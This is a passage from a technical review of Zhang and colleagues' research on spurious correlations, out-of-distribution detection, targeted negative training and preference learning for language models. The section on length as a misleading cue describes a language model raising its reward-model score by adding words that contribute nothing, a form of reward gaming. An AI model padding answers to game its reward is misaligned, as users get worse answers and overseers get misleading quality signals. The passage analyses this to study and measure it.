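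In the simulation, the nuisance gives the classifier extra information because the safe feature is noisy. A bird's body, by contrast, fully determines whether it is a waterbird, so a classifier could reach zero loss without the background. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why classifiers trained in the ordinary way use the background anyway.

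Their explanation uses the margin of an example, which is its label (1 or −1) multiplied by the classifier's numerical output. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and larger when it is more confident in the right answer. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, ordinary training converges towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

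Keeping a classifier's weights small favours features with large values. In the paper's example, one feature always equals the label. A shortcut agrees with the label only 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and another 298 features are pure noise. With only a small weight, the shortcut gives most examples a good margin, and the classifier gets the rest right by memorising their noise. It classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% when the shortcut's relationship with the label was reversed. The classifier had fewer parameters than training examples, although shortcuts are often blamed on very large models.

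The proposed remedy is a loss that pushes all margins towards the same value. One version, which earlier researchers named spectral decoupling, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the output. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 70.8% to 80.5%. Training used no background labels, but the researchers used some to choose the settings. When they chose the settings without those labels, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 78.7%. According to *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), spectral decoupling also complements newer methods that adjust a network after training.

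Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses a similar contrast between shared rules and memorised exceptions. The network learns a common rule for images that fit the spurious correlation but memorises the others one by one, so a fixed perturbation to the inputs flips its answers on those others far more often. The flips identify which images need more weight. Giving those images more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% with no background labels at any stage, compared with 85.8% when the true labels were available.

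The margin account is also a problem for NuRD. As Puli and colleagues note in the 2023 paper, reweighting leads to the same max-margin solution as ordinary training. NuRD's theory describes the best predictor for the reweighted distribution, but training may not find it. Choosing the model that does best on held-out reweighted data probably helps, since that can end training before the network memorises the exceptions.

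### Why a boat on water escapes detection

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li measured how a classifier's reliance on backgrounds affects out-of-distribution detection. They trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on landscapes with no bird. As the match between bird and background in the training data rose from 50% to 90%, the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 79.8%. The classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

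Zhang and Ranganath explain the failure separately for the two main kinds of detector. An output-based detector, such as Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, uses only the classifier's output, so it fails if that output depends mostly on the background.

A feature-based detector uses the representation. The most common one uses the Mahalanobis distance: it fits a Gaussian to each class's features, then measures how far a new input is from the nearest class, taking into account how much the features normally vary. Its results change little with the strength of the correlation but are often poor. Zhang and Ranganath argue that the representation contains the background whether or not the classifier relies on it, so the boat resembles the training images in many features and differs in only a few. A perfect estimate of the feature distribution would still detect the boat, but a slightly wrong one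 may miss it, much as estimation error causes generative models to fail.

For output-based detection, they train the classifier with NuRD's weights but without the joint independence penalty. In theory, reweighting is enough here because the full image already shows the background, so being told the background adds no information. For feature-based detection, they add the penalty to remove the background from the representation.

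A small example shows why the representation must be independent of the nuisance within each class as well as overall. Let $y$ and $z$ be uniform between 0 and 1 for in-distribution inputs, and let OOD inputs have the same $z$ but a $y$ between −1 and 0. Take the representation $r = y + z$, subtracting 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1. For in-distribution inputs, $r$ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $z$, so it is independent of the nuisance. But half of the OOD inputs also have an $r$ between 0 and 1. The representation $r = y$ separates in-distribution from OOD inputs perfectly. Requiring $r$ and $y$ to be jointly independent of $z$ rules out the first representation because, for a fixed $y$, $r$ depends entirely on $z$.

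### Does it improve detection?

The clearest comparison is on Waterbirds with a 70% match between bird and background. Using an output-based score, Zhang and Ranganath got an AUROC of 82.14% with ERM and 86.86% with reweighting. Ming, Yin and Li had previously got 81% with ERM and between 81% and 83% with five domain generalisation methods, which use several training environments to prepare a classifier for new ones.

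Zhang and Ranganath argue that these methods failed because each environment contained a single background. The classifier could then learn separate rules for water and land, and nothing stopped it from relying on either. Some of the methods also force the representation to be independent of the background in the original data. Because the bird and the background are correlated in that data, this removes information about the bird. NuRD avoids this by imposing independence only after reweighting.

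The evidence for the size of the gain is modest. Zhang and Ranganath call it statistically significant, but each average comes from four runs and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a simple unpaired comparison would be borderline. It is also uncertain whether robustness caused the improvement. Accuracy on a balanced test set was 93.1% with ERM and 92.9% with reweighting, so the classifier was no better at recognising birds. The Waterbirds weights also balanced the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, which might have helped by itself. The other results fit the robustness explanation better. On coloured digits with a 90% correlation, reweighting raised balanced accuracy from 49% to 76% and also improved detection.

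*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of the same network, trained in different ways, using 21 detection methods. It finds that ordinary classification accuracy does not reliably predict how well a network detects new objects. The study did not vary spurious correlations, so it does not contradict Zhang and Ranganath, but it is a reason not to assume that their result holds for every improvement in a classifier.

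The method requires knowing the nuisance in advance, although on Waterbirds the outer border of the image worked about as well as the true background label. The penalty adds a lot of computation, because the critic needs two passes of training between every update of the classifier. It also leaves much of the nuisance information in the classifier's features. Zhang and Ranganath could still identify the background from the features of a Waterbirds classifier with an AUROC of 74%, down from 92%.

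They conclude that their approach maintains performance on OOD inputs with unfamiliar nuisances, but one of their results is a serious exception. On red and green digits with a 70% correlation, feature-based detection of blue digits fell from 99.5% with ERM to 65.0% with reweighting and the penalty, and the results varied widely between runs. They attribute this to how the task was built. The digit matches the label only 75% of the time, so each class contains both zeros and ones. Without colour, each class's features form two clusters, and a single Gaussian peaks in the empty space between them. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where that problem does not arise, the same detector reached 100% on house numbers. However, the penalty harmed output-based detection there. With a 90% correlation on Waterbirds, the AUROC on house numbers was 91.5% with ERM and 96.3% with reweighting, but only 69.8% when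 the penalty was added.

### Detectors that need no nuisance labels

Later researchers have looked for ways around these requirements. In *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Yoon, Yoon and colleagues use an image generator to alter the object in a training picture while keeping the nuisance similar. They then train a detector on the results, so that its training includes examples like the boat on water. The detector reached an AUROC of 88% on OOD datasets that resemble the training data, about six points above earlier methods.

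SPROD, the method in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses a pre-trained network without further training. It averages the network's features within each class to get a prototype, then assigns every training image to the nearest prototype. A waterbird nearest to the landbird prototype probably has land behind it, so SPROD makes a separate prototype for such images and recalculates the groups. A new input counts as unfamiliar if it is far from all the prototypes.

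The table gives AUROCs for shared-nuisance inputs with strong spurious correlations. UrbanCars contains cars with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects. The average also includes two larger datasets.

| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Average of five datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 62.3% | 46.0% | 38.5% | 61.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.2% | 57.8% | 91.8% | 72.2% |
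| Nearest neighbours | 98.6% | 54.5% | 91.1% | 80.3% |
| SPROD | 98.8% | 61.6% | 97.4% | 85.0% |

With the same type of network that Zhang and Ranganath used, SPROD reached 98.3% on Waterbirds. Its developers estimated from a plot that Zhang and Ranganath's feature-based method scored below 90%. The comparison is not controlled, because each group generated its own version of the dataset, and these versions can differ in difficulty.

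Much of SPROD's advantage on Waterbirds seems to come from using the pre-trained network without further training. Measuring the distance to the nearest training images works almost as well on that dataset, and SPROD's developers found that further training on it generally made detection worse. Zhang and Ranganath did train their network further, which was necessary to change its representation. The test may also be easier than it sounds, because its OOD images are landscapes with no bird rather than boats, and a network trained on varied photographs may already separate birds from empty scenery.

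CelebA is much harder. The classifier learns to tell blond hair from other colours, with gender as the nuisance, and the OOD inputs are bald men. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution faces, SPROD also accepts 94% of the bald men.

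## What does this work mean for AI safety, and how does it connect to Zhang's work on preferences?

Zhang and her co-authors claim little about AI safety directly. In the 2021 paper on generative models, Zhang and colleagues call detecting unfamiliar inputs "an important step towards safe and reliable machine learning", because predictive models have few guarantees on inputs unlike their training data. They also point out that a detector built from a classifier has the same weakness, because it has to extrapolate to inputs unlike those it learned from. For a picture that could never come from the training distribution, even the true probability of the label "waterbird" is undefined.

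In the ethical statement of their 2023 paper on spurious correlations, Zhang and Ranganath say they expect better out-of-distribution detection to help robots and vehicles identify new objects, and ecologists and public health workers identify new species. They also warn that it would make it easier for bad actors to deploy systems that flag anything departing from a norm those actors have chosen.

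Both papers tested their ideas on standard image datasets, with OOD inputs the researchers picked themselves. Two other papers come closer to practical use.

### Adding a second hospital

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on X-rays from several hospitals stops a model from learning the quirks of one. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as a hospital. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus a second hospital's. They then compared the networks' worst-group accuracy on new images from both hospitals. Here, that means the lowest of four accuracies, measured separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

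Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included images from that hospital. Compton and colleagues attribute this to differences between hospitals in how common each disease is. Edema (fluid in the lungs) appears in 26% of the images in CheXpert but only 1.2% of those in PadChest. In a combined dataset, CheXpert would supply two-thirds of the images but 98% of the edema cases, so recognising the hospital would help a model predict edema.

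Networks can easily tell which hospital an image came from. One network picked the right hospital out of four 73% of the time from only an 8 by 8 pixel patch at the centre of the image. The internal features of the disease classifiers also separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data, but were only 70–80% accurate at classifying disease.

In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on images where guessing from the hospital alone would give the right diagnosis and fell where it would give the wrong one. This is good but indirect evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, because a network that sees a smaller proportion of sick patients may also become less likely to diagnose anyone. Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but rarely with pneumonia, which is harder to predict.

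Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from one hospital until the disease was equally common in both. This improved on the unbalanced data in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33 of them. When adding the second hospital's data had already helped, balancing made the results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it throws images away.

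They also offer an explanation from the theory behind NuRD, that balancing can fail when the image does not fully reveal the nuisance. That seems less convincing here, since the networks could nearly always identify the hospital. Even for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), where balancing failed most often, the features identified the hospital 93% of the time.

### Searching for new particles

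In particle physics, an unfamiliar input could be a discovery. Physicists call the known processes they want to ignore "backgrounds." A common approach is to train a generative model on the most frequent background, then look for events that fit the model badly. *Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning* (Gandrakota, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a representation learned from several types of background, which gives the detector more information about which differences matter.

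Their second change is to decorrelation, which makes a detector's score independent of a chosen quantity, typically mass. Physicists often look for a new particle as a bump in a plot of masses, and a score that depends on mass could create a false bump. Gandrakota and colleagues extend decorrelation to several backgrounds, using the same kind of mutual information penalty as NuRD, according to Zhang's slides. They report a benefit on a dataset of particle decays at the Large Hadron Collider. This is the most direct application of Zhang's earlier methods, and it suits them unusually well because physicists know in advance which quantity the detector should ignore.

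### Removing unwanted text

Also in 2024, Zhang applied related ideas to language models, which give some probability to text they should never produce. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) asked how to stop a model from producing such text while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. The work took place during an internship at Google.

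Their target is the original distribution with the unwanted outputs removed:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is unwanted}\\ p_{\text{old}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the third is an insult. The target gives them 62.5%, 37.5% and 0%. Of all distributions that exclude the insult, this one is closest to the original in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Earlier methods also lower the probability of the insult, but they do not specify how to divide that probability between the other words, so giving the first word 100% would meet their objectives equally well.

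In targeted negative training, the model first generates text, and a person or program marks the unwanted words. A copy of the model then learns to match target probabilities for the next word at every position. These targets are easy to calculate exactly because a language model already computes a probability for every possible next word.

The main experiments used T5, a small language model with 220 million parameters. One task was to avoid toxic replies to online comments, and the other was to avoid made-up details in news summaries. The table compares the methods after each had removed at least 75% of the unwanted outputs. BLEU measures the overlap between the new model's text and the original model's. The last column shows how many outputs contained stray question marks, a sign of damage to the model.

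| Task and method | Unwanted outputs | Similarity (BLEU) | Stray "??" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity, original model | 8.2% | 100 | 4 |
| Toxicity, earlier method (unlikelihood) | 1.7% | 37.1 | 1,122 |
| Toxicity, targeted negative training | 1.0% | 60.2 | 3 |
| Made-up details, original model | 21.3% | 100 | 0 |
| Made-up details, earlier method (unlikelihood) | 3.4% | 50.3 | 324 |
| Made-up details, targeted negative training | 3.7% | 49.2 | 67 |

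The new method has a large advantage on toxicity. On made-up details, it did less damage but stayed no closer to the original. With a billion-parameter model, it gave the better trade-off only until it had removed about half of the made-up details. Beyond that point, the earlier methods kept more of the original text but produced many more garbled outputs.

Simple automatic rules and classifiers labeled text as toxic or made up, so the figures measure how precisely the method follows those labels and are a weaker measure of toxicity itself. The method also removes only what someone has marked. If the second word in the example were another insult that nobody had flagged, its probability would rise from 30% to 37.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest repeating the process as new problems appear.

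### Length as a misleading cue

Marking individual words works for insults, but it is harder to mark what makes one answer more helpful than another. Developers therefore often use preference learning, which trains a model on people's choices between alternative outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to a prompt $x$, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If $r$ is its score, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimises the average of

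$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

A reward model can lower this loss by using any feature that helps predict the choice, whether or not that feature makes an answer better. Length is a well-known example. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, cite earlier work by Singhal and others showing that people usually prefer the longer answer. Suppose this is true of 65% of pairs. A reward model that used only which answer was longer could then reduce its average loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.647. If the reward model relies on length, the language model can raise its score by adding words that contribute nothing. Length may have been correlated with quality in the answers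 that people compared, but the correlation no longer holds once training favours length itself.

This is the same problem as the water behind the waterbirds, and NuRD's reweighting step would apply in principle. Pairs in which the longer answer won would get a weight of 0.5/0.65, or 0.77, and the others would get 0.5/0.35, or 1.43, so that length no longer predicted the choice. But length is less clearly a nuisance than the background of a photograph. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, and treating length as irrelevant would remove some of what people value.

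### Do models learn the rankings?

In a paper with Chen, Malladi and colleagues, Zhang examined whether preference learning makes models give preferred answers a higher likelihood than rejected ones. They call the proportion of answer pairs for which this happens ranking accuracy. Most of the models they tested, including chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, scored below 60% on common datasets.

On one of these datasets, four models scored between 40% and 42%, or between 53% and 54% after an adjustment for length. An answer's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods. People tend to prefer longer answers, which is part of the reason the unadjusted scores are below 50%. Perfect training on the same objectives would typically have given between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and the adjustment.

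Chen and colleagues traced much of the gap to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a model $\pi$ that starts as a copy of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x)] + \beta c\big), \qquad c = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x),$$

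where $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The constant $c$ is positive if the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. When the two answers become equally likely under $\pi$, the first term is zero, so the ranking is correct only once the loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

The loss can have to fall a long way before the ranking changes. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and the reference model makes each token of the rejected answer about 10% more likely on average. Then $c$ is about 20, and with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127. Meanwhile, training can lower the average loss by widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of its wrong rankings by the time its loss on held-out data was lowest.

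A model with low ranking accuracy can still write good answers, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, it rose along with the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers, but later the two moved in opposite directions. Their safety discussion focuses on models that judge other models or improve themselves, where poor rankings could create harmful feedback loops. They also note that DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, which shifts probability to text outside the dataset, some of which may be undesirable.

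### Win rate

If neither the loss nor the ranking shows how good a model is, developers need another measure. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that it should be win rate, the probability that people prefer the model's answer to a rival's:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{rival}}\big[\,p(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\,\big].$$

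They derive this from two conditions. First, with one prompt, one answer and one rival answer, the score must be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that people prefer the model's answer. Second, with many prompts and answers, the score must be the average of these individual scores, weighted by how often each prompt and answer occurs. The only remaining choice is $h$, and ordinary win rate uses the probability itself.

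The proof is short because most of the result follows from the second condition. That condition rules out judging a model by its worst answers, which someone worried about rare but catastrophic outputs might want to do. A suitable $h$ can penalise very unpopular answers more heavily, but it still produces an average.

Zhang and Ranganath use win rate to compare training methods. RLHF optimises a form of it, but DPO's loss can improve while its win rate falls. For example, the model may get better at ranking the pairs in its dataset but produce more bad answers of a kind the dataset does not contain. Finetuning on the preferred answers is limited in a different way. In theory, it raises the win rate over the original model from 50% by twice the variance in how much people like that model's answers. If half the answers were good, half were bad, and good ones always beat bad ones, finetuning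 would raise the win rate to 62.5%, while a model that always gave good answers would reach 75%. If people liked all the answers equally, finetuning would not raise the win rate.

In experiments, RLHF did worse than this theory predicts. Some versions of win rate optimisation lost to the model they started from, with win rates as low as 34%. The reward model's errors did not seem to be the main cause. On one dataset, RLHF with a learned reward model won 55–70% of comparisons, but only 42–55% when the researchers replaced the reward model with the judge that decided the winners. The training loss predicted success better than the choice of objective, which suggests the difficulty lay in optimisation. However, the judge was itself a model trained on preference data, so if it favoured long answers, the experiment would have counted that as a genuine human preference.

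Win rate also averages over people who disagree. If 60% of users always prefer one style of answer, a model can maximise its win rate by never giving the other 40% what they want, unless the prompt identifies the user. The Community Alignment project addresses this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. When the candidate answers are so alike, people's choices between them reveal little about how their values differ. The researchers therefore prompted models for varied answers and collected 233,319 comparisons, which they published at ICLR 2026.

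### From detection to preferences

The abstract of Zhang's dissertation partly explains how she moved from out-of-distribution detection to language models. She concluded that the detection failures came from "estimation error from standard training of existing architectures", so she turned to ways of finetuning models that go beyond maximum likelihood. Targeted negative training fits this description closely.

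The abstract of *A Probabilistic Perspective on the Reliability and Alignment of Generative Models* does not mention preferences, but the finetuning it describes probably includes learning from them. It says this finetuning goes beyond maximum likelihood on examples from the distribution of interest, and the win rate paper introduces preference learning with the same contrast. It is less clear why she chose preferences in particular. In her 2024 talk, she goes from OOD detection to particle physics without mentioning them, and her NYU profile lists generalisation, calibration and OOD detection among her interests. *Publications*, a list on what appears to be her own website, ends in 2021. The win rate paper cites the study of rankings but none of her papers on OOD detection.

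The two areas of research still have similarities. In 2021, Zhang and her co-authors showed that an image model could give digits a low likelihood, although ordinary training did not find that solution. The win rate experiments similarly found that RLHF training fell short of what the objective allowed. Missing data also matter in both areas. A generative model can go wrong on house numbers because its training data contain none, and DPO's loss does not directly penalise bad answers that are missing from its preference pairs. These parallels do not show that one project led to the other, and many machine learning researchers study the same problems.

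Zhang's work on spurious correlations has the weakest connection to her later work on preferences. Response length would be an obvious nuisance to study in preference data, but Chen and colleagues adjust for it only when they measure rankings, and the win rate paper takes the judge's preferences as given.
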